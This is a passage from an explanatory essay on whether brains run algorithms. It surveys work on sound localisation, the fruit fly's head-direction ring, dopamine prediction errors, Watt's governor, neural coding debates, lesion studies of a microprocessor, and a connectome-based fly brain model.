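Eliasmith presents his conclusion as conditional on his criteria, and says that other descriptions can still be useful along the way. The conclusion depends heavily on his demand for a single kind of description. Without it, a psychologist could use control theory for turning the head and a step-by-step algorithm for mental long division. Eliasmith replies that anyone who mixes descriptions needs a principled rule for when to switch. That is reasonable, but brains may not be easy to describe in one way.

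His evidence for control theory also comes largely from models built with a method that he and Charles Anderson developed. The models cover hearing in barn owls, navigation in rats, swimming in zebrafish and some reasoning with language. They show that the method works for many tasks, but they aren't compared with the best rival model for each task.

### Why a computer could not replace a spleen

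Byrnes thinks "algorithm" is the right word for nearly everything the brain does. In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, he starts with a mechanical adder, which runs the algorithm for adding binary numbers even though it has no software to separate from its hardware. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a far more complicated algorithm that nobody yet knows.

He accepts that the brain also has some physical jobs. Some of its cells detect light, sense the concentration of the blood, release hormones or make muscles contract. He estimates that these cells make up about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the central nervous system. Most of them are in the retina, which has about 200 million cells.

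Suppose future surgeons removed the other 99.8 per cent and connected the remaining neurons by radio to a computer outside the body. Byrnes claims that if the computer were fast enough and had the right program, the person would be as competent as before and as likely to survive and have children. He then imagines doing the same to a spleen. An animal with 0.2 per cent of its spleen cells and a radio link would do worse than before, because the spleen does physical work that a computer can't do. A computer also can't produce stomach acid or carry oxygen from the lungs to the blood. So the claim that the brain runs an algorithm has content, because the same claim would be false of other organs.

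Byrnes replies to several objections. He says noise isn't a problem, because some algorithms use random numbers, and some also work with continuous quantities. The brain's close connection with the body isn't a problem either, because algorithms can have inputs and outputs. The brain rewires itself, but an algorithm can also do different calculations in different circumstances. He adds that psychedelic drugs should be very clear evidence for his view, because small molecules that bind to receptors on neurons can transform a person's beliefs and perceptions. This last argument is weak, because the drugs show only that the mind depends on what happens in the brain, which someone who preferred a control-theoretic description would also expect.

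Artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps, which one reader brought up, don't refute Byrnes, because each of them does physical work. Replacing a heart takes something that pumps, and he allows only a computer and some radio links. The cells that set the rhythm of the heartbeat are a harder case. An electronic pacemaker can take over much of their job by sending signals, so by Byrnes's test these cells also run an algorithm. He could accept this, but it suggests that the test identifies tissue whose main job is to send the right signals at the right time, whether or not the tissue goes through steps to produce them.

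If the replacement would work, then most neurons matter to the rest of the body only through the signals they help to produce, and another material could produce the same signals. This is a form of multiple realizability. Intel Alan's ten minutes do not count against it, because Byrnes requires the computer to be fast enough.

Nobody has done anything close to this experiment, so the case depends on theory. Byrnes cites the Church–Turing thesis to support the claim that a computer could do the brain's information processing, but the thesis doesn't show this, as Copeland and Piccinini explain. His argument that neurons obey ordinary physics supports the claim better, and Eliasmith's point about noise also supports it.

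The experiment would tell us much less about how the brain works, because "the right program" could be any program that sends the right signals on time. One program might search a stored list of directions to locate the twig. Another might imitate many neurons settling together. A third might solve the membrane equations for every missing cell in tiny steps. All three could keep the patient alive. If the surgeons used the third, they would have a working replacement without having discovered any algorithm in the brain, since the program's steps would belong to the method for solving the equations.

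Another reader raised a similar objection, worrying that people hear "algorithm" and conclude that brains compute in much the same way as computers. In the reader's deliberately far-fetched example, the brain uses a quantum algorithm that takes an ordinary computer 100,000 times as much work to imitate. A fast enough computer could still replace the brain, but it would work in a completely different way.

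Byrnes answered that the ideas in present and future textbooks on algorithms are the right ones for explaining how brains navigate and avoid threats, just as optics is right for explaining how eyes form images. In both cases we would also need to understand the biology. This claim is more interesting than the one about replacement because it is about explanation. But the replacement experiment does not support it, since any fast enough program would succeed. Supporting the claim requires examples in which an algorithm has explained something about a brain that other descriptions could not.

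### What a brain has time to compute

Limits on time can also help researchers reject theories before anyone knows the mechanism. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that people can only have cognitive capacities that can be computed with realistic amounts of time and memory.

Suppose a psychologist proposes that people packing a suitcase always choose the best combination of items, taking into account how useful the items are together. With *n* items there are 2ⁿ combinations. Someone who could check a thousand combinations a second would need about a second for 10 items, 17 minutes for 20 and 35 years for 40. People pack faster than this, so they can't be checking every combination.

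They might have a quicker method, so the psychologist needs to know whether one exists. Computer scientists can often show that a problem is NP-hard. This means that a method for solving it in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*) would also give such a method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

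An NP-hard theory isn't necessarily wrong, because people may face only the easy cases. Van Rooij pointed out that some hard problems become manageable when one feature of the situation stays small. For example, a method might take 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *n* is the number of items and *k* is the number that clash with others. With 40 items, 5 of which clash, it needs only 1,280 steps. The theory then predicts that people will pack well when few items clash and start to fail when many do. An experimenter can test this by making more items clash while keeping the total the same.

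Some arguments of this kind now need revision. Many proofs that limit how fast an algorithm can run assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anyone who rejected a theory of cognition because of results that depended on the hypothesis now needs another reason. Proofs that a problem is NP-hard do not depend on it. An algorithm can also take less than exponential time and still be too slow for a brain. One that took 2 to the power *n*/log₂ *n* steps would need about 10³⁰ steps when *n* is 1,000.

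Tractability is too coarse a test to separate the two palindrome machines, because it treats *n* and *n*² steps alike. An experimenter could tell them apart by timing them, because each time the length of a long word doubles, the two-tape machine takes about twice as long and the one-tape machine about four times as long, however fast their parts are. Measuring how people's response times grow with the size of a task can give similar clues about how their memory is organised, although different mechanisms can produce the same growth.

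## Have computational descriptions explained how brains work?

Response times can rule out some theories of how a brain does a task. To explain how it does the task, researchers also have to work out what the problem is, what procedure solves it, and which cells carry the procedure out. The British neuroscientist David Marr treated these as three levels of explanation in his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982.

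### Marr's three levels

Marr's example was a cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, describes what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived addition from the rules shoppers expect it to follow: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two batches, and returning an item cancels its price. Multiplying the prices would break some of these rules. The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and what algorithm it uses, for example decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the physical mechanism, such as cogs or transistors.

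For the listener and the twig, the top level is the problem of working out the angle θ from the delay *t*. The middle level might be a search through a list, and the bottom level is nerve cells. Marr tried to describe vision as a series of well-defined operations, and Brette thinks this had limited success. A fair test of such a description is whether it predicted something researchers later measured, preferably the effect of an intervention. Predicting the effects of interventions was also one of Eliasmith's criteria.

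### Finding a sound with delay lines

In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for locating sounds. In his model, nerve fibres from the two ears run in opposite directions past a row of cells, and each cell fires most when impulses from both ears reach it together. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so its impulse gets further along the row before it meets the one from the right. The position of the most active cell therefore indicates the sound's direction.

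Suppose there are five cells in a row, and an impulse takes 0.1 milliseconds to travel from one to the next. If the sound reaches both ears at once, the impulses meet at the middle cell. If it reaches the left ear 0.2 milliseconds earlier, the left impulse crosses three gaps in 0.3 milliseconds, while the right one starts 0.2 milliseconds late and crosses one gap, so they meet at the fourth cell from the left.

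Jeffress's 1948 model predicts that fibres from the two ears run in opposite directions along a row of cells, with travel times that change steadily along the row. In 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported this arrangement in the brainstem of barn owls. Fibres from the two ears entered a layer of cells from opposite sides, and impulses arrived later the further they had to go. The cells responded most when the difference in travel times cancelled the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other.

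Mammals turned out to be different. Gerbils have small heads, so a sound reaches one ear at most about 0.13 milliseconds before the other. Many of the cells that compare input from the two ears, especially those tuned to low frequencies, respond best to longer delays, which no outside sound can produce. Sierksma and Borst (2024), in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons*, describe the alternative as slope coding, in which a cell fires more and more as the sound moves towards the opposite side of the head, without ever reaching its peak rate.

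A simple calculation shows why this might suit a small animal. Suppose a cell's firing, as a fraction of its maximum, is

½[1 + cos 2π*f*(*t* − *b*)],

where *f* is the frequency of a pure tone, *t* is the delay, and *b* is the cell's preferred delay. Count delays as positive when the sound reaches the opposite ear first. For a tone of 750 hertz, two cells would respond like this:

| Delay (milliseconds) | Cell that prefers 0 | Cell that prefers 0.24 |
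|---|---|---|
| −0.13 (cell's own side) | 91% | 41% |
| 0 (straight ahead) | 100% | 71% |
| 0.13 (opposite side) | 91% | 93% |

The cell that responds most at 0 hardly changes its response and responds identically to the two sides, while the other cell distinguishes all three directions. At higher frequencies the peaks are narrower, so a row of them becomes more useful. Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best arrangement depends on the size of the head and the frequency of the sound. People use delays for pure tones only up to about 1.5 to 2 kilohertz, according to *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, but barn owls can use them at several kilohertz.

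The gerbil recordings don't fit slope coding perfectly either. Sierksma and Borst varied the delay while recording from gerbils of different ages. In gerbils 20 or 21 days old, the cells preferred an average delay of 0.28 milliseconds, well outside the natural range. In adults the average was 0.04 milliseconds, and about 65 per cent of the cells preferred a delay within the range. Nobody yet knows why some cells seem to use their peaks and others their slopes. When Sierksma and Borst played clicks to one ear at a time, the difference between a cell's response times for the two ears predicted its preferred delay fairly well (the correlation was 0.7). So travel times matter in mammals, as Jeffress thought, but there is no persuasive evidence that the cells form an ordered map of delays.

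Computability could not have settled which scheme animals use, because both can turn a delay into a direction, as can others. In *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction via a Massively Collaborative Process*, Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues (2025) trained networks of simulated nerve cells on a simplified version of the task. The networks learned to subtract pairs of signals to find the pair that cancelled out. They had seemed to be detecting coincidences, because they became more accurate when the cells kept a trace of their input for less time. A model with six parameters reproduced the networks' behaviour very closely, but it didn't obviously match anything known in the auditory system. The networks had found a good solution to the problem at Marr's top level, but researchers learned little from them about the other levels in animals. To choose between the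 schemes, researchers needed anatomy and recordings from owls and gerbils.

### A compass in the fly's brain

Some cells in a rat's brain fire only when its head points in a particular direction. In the 1990s theorists proposed that such cells work as a ring. Each cell excites those with similar preferred directions, and inhibition holds back the rest, so that only one bump of activity can survive. In a simple version, the activity *u* of the cell that prefers direction θ obeys

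τ d*u*(θ)/d*t* = −*u*(θ) + Σ *w*(θ − θ′) *F*(*u*(θ′)),

where the sum runs over all cells θ′ in the ring, *w* is the strength of a connection, *F* converts activity into firing, and τ sets how fast the cells respond. If the connections are equally strong in both directions, the bump stays where it is. If those in one direction are stronger, the bump moves. Kechen Zhang showed in 1996 that the imbalance could be arranged to make the bump's speed exactly proportional to it. If the imbalance follows the animal's turning speed, the bump adds up the turns and so keeps track of the heading, even in the dark.

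The ring was a way of drawing the theory, and nobody expected the cells in a rat's brain to be arranged in a circle. But fruit flies have a ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, in the middle of their brains. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held flies in place under a microscope and let them walk on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that moved as they turned. The flies carried a protein that glowed brighter in active cells. A single bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned relative to the landmarks on the display. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though errors built up, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

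These recordings agreed with the theory, but they didn't show that the ring sustained the bump, because input from elsewhere might have been producing it at each moment. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to excite cells in a different part of the ring in tethered, flying flies. A new bump appeared and the old one vanished. The circuit then maintained the artificial bump, which behaved like a natural one. If outside input had been producing the bump, the original should have survived, and the artificial one should have disappeared when the light went off.

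The theory also required cells that would push the bump round. In the same year Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues described two sets of cells, one for clockwise and one for anticlockwise shifts, with wiring offset in the way needed to do this. Stimulating them moved the bump predictably. Without them, the compass failed to track the fly's heading properly in the dark.

This is about as good a case as computational neuroscience has. The theory described the kinds of parts and connections to look for, and interventions on them had the predicted effects. The circuit converts a history of turns into a heading, which supports the claim that it computes a function. But the equation contains no elementary steps, and the bump slides continuously in the model. As far as anyone knows, the fly keeps track of its heading without running an algorithm in the strict sense.

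### Dopamine and errors of prediction

The theory of dopamine came from computer science and is closer to an algorithm. Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others, and many popular accounts treat it as a pleasure signal. In a learning method called temporal-difference learning, a program estimates the value *V* of each situation, meaning the reward it expects to follow. After each step it calculates an error,

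δ = *r* + γ*V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation),

where *r* is the reward it has just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a small multiple of δ to its estimate for the old situation.

Suppose a bell rings at an unpredictable time and is followed by juice worth 1, with γ set to 1. The theory predicts these errors:

| | At the bell | When the juice is due |
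|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | +1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had seen this pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells fired a burst after unexpected juice, but once a monkey had learned that a cue meant juice was coming, the burst came after the cue instead. If the juice then didn't come, the cells' firing dropped at the time it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made the connection between these recordings and the equation well known. Schultz had made many of the recordings earlier, so the match alone is weaker evidence than the fly experiments.

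Later tests were stronger and used an effect psychologists call blocking. If a tone already predicts juice perfectly and an experimenter adds a light, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the animal should learn nothing about the light. In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz found that dopamine cells responded little to a blocked cue on its own, although it had been paired with juice as often as a control cue. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine cells in rats when an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue that would otherwise have been blocked.

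The main recent challenge to the prediction-error theory of dopamine came from Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues in 2022. They proposed that animals mostly learn by looking back from a reward to see what usually comes before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times, and the dopamine responses grew. They argued that this fit their theory, whereas under the prediction-error theory the responses should have shrunk as the mice came to expect rewards in that place.

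Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which mice first learned that an odour predicted a reward. The mice then received extra rewards between trials. When these came without warning, the original odour evoked less licking and less dopamine. When a different odour preceded each extra reward, neither changed. Jeong and colleagues' model did not predict this difference. The prediction-error theory can explain it, because unannounced rewards make the time between trials valuable. If that time is worth 0.4 and the odour raises the value to 1, the prediction error is only 0.6.

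This reply works only if the modeller divides the waiting time into suitable situations. Theorists who choose these situations after seeing the results have some of the same freedom as a philosopher labelling the temperatures of a rock. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this worry by using the same kind of error to train neural networks, which developed similar divisions without anyone specifying them. However, their experiment doesn't explain the growing responses to random rewards. There is good evidence that dopamine helps animals learn from errors, but researchers still disagree about which errors and over what periods.

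### The steam engine that adjusts itself

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that cognitive scientists had been too quick to look for algorithms at all. He used the example of a steam engine that has to run at a steady speed even when the load or the boiler pressure changes. An engineer could build a governor that follows a list of instructions:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
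2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve.
5. Go back to the first instruction.

James Watt's governor does the job without instructions. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards and partly close the steam valve through a linkage. As it slows down, they fall and open the valve. If φ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, then

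d²φ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² sin φ cos φ − (*g*/*l*) sin φ − *r* dφ/d*t*,

where ω is the engine's speed, *n* is a gearing constant, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms, and *r* now stands for friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms out, the second pulls them down and the third slows them.

At a steady speed, the arms settle at the angle φ where cos φ = *g*/[*l*(*n*ω)²]. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 48 degrees when the spindle turns 67 times a minute, 59 degrees at 76 turns and 66 degrees at 86. The angle also affects the speed by moving the valve, so each continuously affects how the other changes. Van Gelder called this coupling.

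Van Gelder finds no algorithm in the governor because it has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting. Its arms respond to the speed and move the valve at the same time. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, considers the reply that the governor is equivalent to a table listing a valve setting for each speed. He answers that a device with such a table would still have to measure the speed, look up the setting and then move the valve.

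Van Gelder also denied that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. The angle corresponds to the speed only when the engine is running steadily, but the governor matters most when the speed is changing. The angle both controls the speed and responds to it, so he thought "representation" was too simple a word for the relationship.

The philosopher Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, disagrees. He thinks a representation stands in for something, and that something else uses it for that reason. The speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, so Watt added arms whose angle could. To understand why the arms are there, we have to see that their angle stands in for the speed. Bechtel accepts that the angle lags behind when the speed changes, but he argues that an out-of-date representation is still a representation, and that it can change the thing it represents.

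Bechtel's argument is persuasive about the angle, but it doesn't address van Gelder's point about steps. Bechtel explains the governor by its parts, without using the list of instructions. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, go further and conclude that Watt's governor computes. On their account, computing requires a representation, a physical process that reliably gives the same answer as the abstract calculation, and something that uses the result. They treat the engine as the user, standing in for the engineer who designed it. By this standard every control system computes, including a thermostat and a driver adjusting a car heater. They also accept that the governor's cycle may be better described by the infinitely small time intervals of calculus than by separate steps, which is close to van Gelder's view.

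The equation and Bechtel's account are useful for different purposes. Bechtel's account explains why disconnecting the linkage would leave the engine unregulated, even with the arms swinging normally. The equation, combined with one for the engine, can predict when the arms will overshoot so badly that the engine's speed keeps rising and falling, which was a real problem with governors.

A comparison with an engine isn't evidence about brains, so van Gelder also pointed to experiments. One of his examples was work by the psychologist Scott Kelso on people wagging their two index fingers. At low speeds they can move the fingers either in step or in opposition. As they speed up, the opposed pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into step. When they slow down again, the opposed pattern becomes possible only at a speed somewhat below the one where it collapsed. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso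 and Herbert Bunz described this with

dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ,

where φ is now how far one finger is out of step with the other. The opposed pattern is stable only while *b* is more than a quarter of *a*, and *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up. The model implies that the timing should become more variable just before the switch, and Kelso and colleagues measured this soon afterwards. This dynamical description therefore passes the same test as the ring, although it says much less about which nerve cells are involved.

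### Who reads the neural code?

Neuroscientists often say that a cell's firing "encodes" a sound's direction or a line's orientation. Brette criticized this usage in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2019). One of his objections is that such a code usually depends on facts about the experiment that the cell's firing doesn't contain.

The firing rate of the cell in the table that prefers a delay of 0.24 milliseconds depends on the tone's frequency as well as the sound's direction. At 750 hertz, the cell fires at 71 per cent of its maximum when the sound is straight ahead. At 1,500 hertz, the same formula gives 71 per cent for a delay of 0.12 milliseconds, when the sound is almost as far to one side as it can be. The experimenter knows which tone is playing and can work out the direction from the firing rate, but other cells in the gerbil's brain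 can't do so from that rate alone. They could still find the direction by combining signals from many cells, but then the one cell's firing rate isn't the code.

A correlation can also be informative to a scientist without any part of the brain using it. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used brain scans to work out which of eight orientations of stripes a person was looking at. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, and the pattern of those changes carried information about the stripes, but nobody thinks the person saw the stripes by reading that pattern. Similarly, an engineer who knows the angle, speed and acceleration of the arms on Watt's governor can use the equation to calculate the engine's exact speed, even while that speed is changing, but the valve responds only to the angle.

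Brette also objects that the word "code" suggests a chain, in which one part of the brain writes a message and another reads it. Signals in the brain run in loops, and an impulse is an event that affects other cells, not an average calculated by an experimenter.

Commentators disagreed about how much Brette's criticism undermines the coding metaphor. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied that he had misunderstood the causal claims researchers make when they talk about coding. They argued that dividing a system into parts and asking what each contributes is coherent, and essential for building models of the brain. Alex Gomez-Marin was more sympathetic to Brette, and warned against confusing the scientist's view of the world with the animal's. In his response, Brette compared the coding metaphor to a bureaucracy, with neurons as officials passing documents to one another.

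Barack and Jaegle are right that analysing a brain by its parts doesn't commit anyone to a simple chain of messages. But Brette's objection still applies whenever the only evidence for a code is that an experimenter can read it. Bechtel offers a way to meet this objection. He agrees that correlation isn't enough and that a signal is a representation only if something uses it. Researchers can look for that use by changing the signal and watching what the animal does.

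Green, Maimon and colleagues tested the fly's compass this way in 2019. They let tethered flies walk long distances in a direction the flies chose, then briefly pushed the bump of neural activity to another part of the ring. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position.

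## Would biologists' methods let them understand a radio or a microprocessor?

The researchers who shifted the fly's compass already had a theory of how it worked. Biologists often have no such theory, and start by cataloguing a system's parts and removing them to see what goes wrong. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined them doing this to a radio, which engineers already understand.

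### A broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, but he felt that the more facts they learned, the less they understood. To find out whether their methods were to blame, he imagined them trying to repair an old transistor radio, with about a hundred components, that his wife had brought from Russia.

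The biologists first get money for a large supply of identical working radios. They sort the parts into families by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and see which ones stop playing. One researcher finds a vital wire that leads to the aerial and names the aerial the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite part that some radios need instead and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio uses.

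Eventually the biologists have a complete catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of each removal. They can fix a radio with a burnt part, because they can see the damage and replace it. But they will probably fail if the parts are intact and badly adjusted. For example, a simple tuning circuit with a coil of inductance *L* and a capacitor of capacitance *C* picks out the frequency

*f* = 1/(2π√(*LC*)).

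A radio's tuning circuit with an inductance of 200 microhenries and a capacitance of 127 picofarads selects a station at about 1,000 kilohertz. If someone turns a screw that raises the capacitance by 10 per cent, the frequency falls to about 950 kilohertz and the radio loses the station, although no part looks damaged. An engineer who knows the formula for the circuit's frequency can work out which way to turn the screw.

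Lazebnik thought the engineer's advantage was a formal language. Circuit diagrams use standard symbols and give the values needed for calculations, while biologists' diagrams often show a favourite protein surrounded by arrows. He wanted biology students to learn a similar language. He answered the objection that cells were too complex for this by arguing that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

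That is a good reason to doubt the catalogue, but it doesn't show that engineers would do better with a cell. Engineers know what radios are for and how people usually design them, and somebody probably drew a diagram before building the radio. Lazebnik admitted that his own radio was still broken partly because he had lost its diagram.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with hammers and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Other researchers learn to recognise broken disk controllers from patterns of heat, without finding out how the controllers work. The story suggests that such methods can be useful for diagnosis even when they explain little.

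### Neuroscience on a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran real experiments of this kind. They chose the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and is almost identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out the connections between 3,510 transistors. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record every transistor. The behaviours they used were ten seconds each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

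Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The adding circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards this kind of explanation.

They first considered an algorithm that had sorted the transistors around three registers into groups by their connections. One group held values from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, two groups mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. A neuroscientist might have taken these groups for cell types, but the transistors are all physically of one type. The groups reflect real differences in wiring but don't reveal how the processor works.

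Jonas and Kording then lesioned the chip by forcing each transistor permanently on. They counted a lesion as disabling a game if the chip failed to draw the game's first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) The test doesn't show that any of the 186 transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. A transistor stuck on does no harm in a game that only ever needs it on. And if only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first picture, the transistors for that instruction will seem to belong to Donkey Kong, although any other game could use them. The 1,565 transistors in the first row aren't necessarily useless either, because the test stopped at the first picture.

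Neuroscientists also describe cells by tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse, and compared the rate of switching with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both switching and brightness changed from one stage of the game to the next.

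The other analyses had similar problems:

| Analysis | What it suggested | Why it misled or didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among 64 transistors | pairs are nearly independent, but larger groups are strongly coordinated, as in brain recordings | simple switches can produce this pattern, so it is a poor clue to how a system works |
| Average activity in each region | regions have their own rhythms, with a brain-like mix of frequencies | the rhythms are by-products of the chip's work |
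| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | the registers influence the accumulator (where results of arithmetic go), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | the first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Reduction of all the activity to six components | some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | this is true, but it reveals little about what the chip calculates |

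A simple example helps explain the first row. Suppose two switches are each on half the time at random, and a third is on when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three switches look unrelated, but all three are never on together. If they were independent, that would happen one time in eight.

Jonas and Kording's study works like a control experiment. If an analysis gives brain-like results on a chip for which the usual interpretation is false, the same results from a brain can't establish that interpretation. The study doesn't rule out other experiments that could reveal how the chip works. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the chip's instructions, perhaps by making it repeat one sum. If they had started with the theory that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

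### Is a chip a fair test for methods meant for brains?

The chip should be easier to understand than a brain because it behaves the same way every time, has only one type of transistor, and was designed in modules. Neurons are partly random, and a human brain has hundreds of types of them. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

But the chip is harder to understand in one respect, because it is a general-purpose computer. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor, so no method could have found a Donkey Kong part in the chip. Some parts of brains, though, have fairly specific jobs. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022) traced the neurons through which a sweet taste makes a fruit fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. Activating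 any type of neuron in this pathway made flies extend the proboscis, so it is reasonable to call them feeding neurons, even if they also do other things.

The same experiments show another way lesions can mislead. Silencing one type of neuron at a time weakened the response when the neurons came just after the taste cells, but not when they were nearer the muscles, even though activating those neurons produced the movement. In the chip, by contrast, 55 per cent of lesions stopped at least one game. Brains can often work around a missing part, so a lesion with no effect is weak evidence that the part was doing nothing.

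### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij object to the idea of reverse engineering the mind. They argue that reverse engineering a substance and reverse engineering a computer are incompatible methods, and that neither works on something nobody engineered.

Their example of a substance is Chinese porcelain, which Europeans spent centuries trying to copy. Florence produced a softer version in about 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. The copier must find ingredients and a method that produce the right properties, such as whiteness and translucency. With 50 possible ingredients there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, before anyone chooses quantities or firing times. Each property that matches is further evidence of success.

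Their example of a computer is IBM's System/360, which went on sale in 1965. By 1971 the Soviet bloc had produced the first of its own compatible machines. A copy *c* succeeds if it gives the same output as the original machine *t* for every program *P* and input *i*:

*c*(*P*, *i*) = *t*(*P*, *i*).

A copy's internals don't have to match the original's, and one of the Soviet-bloc machines combined features that no single IBM model had. In both cases, the copiers also relied on industrial espionage, which can't be used to study brains.

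Guest and colleagues point out that physical resemblance, which helps the potter, can mislead someone studying computers. Two identical laptops can show different pictures, while a laptop and a tiny single-board computer can play the same video. Many neuroscientists say that the mind computes, yet they judge their models by how well the models' activity correlates with brain recordings.

They are right to be wary of correlations, as the brightness-tuned transistors show. Their claim of incompatibility is less convincing when the aim is to explain a particular machine rather than build a replacement. The team that reconstructed the 6502 copied its structure from photographs, and the resulting simulation runs the original games. Structure and function were both useful there, as they were in working out how owls locate sounds.

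The claim that nobody can reverse engineer a brain also depends partly on how "reverse engineer" is defined. Guest and colleagues use a definition that covers only things people made. Neuroscientists can still take a brain apart, measure it and disturb it, and fruit flies are now the best test of how much they can learn this way.

### A model of the fly's brain with one free parameter

A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published one for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons, according to 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a report for the newspaper China Science Daily. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this connectome to simulate 127,400 neurons. Their model adds input from other cells to the simple equation for a nerve cell's membrane,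 so that each cell's voltage *v* obeys

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀))/*T*,

where *V*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the added input. When a cell fires, *g* in each cell it contacts changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, upwards if the first cell is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The change then fades over about 5 milliseconds. A cell fires when it reaches −45 millivolts. These equations imply that a resting cell needs about 160 excitatory synapses to be active at the same moment.

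The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The cells differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells, and they stay silent until something excites them.

Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. They then used light to activate each type in living flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
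|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent. But predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87 per cent, so the better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types the model predicted would produce the movement did so. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91 per cent held. Excluding the 106 in the table, 84 per cent held.

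Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste cells, which respond to low levels of salt, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these cells would inhibit extension of the proboscis, except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but the model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, which can't be seen from the direct connections alone.

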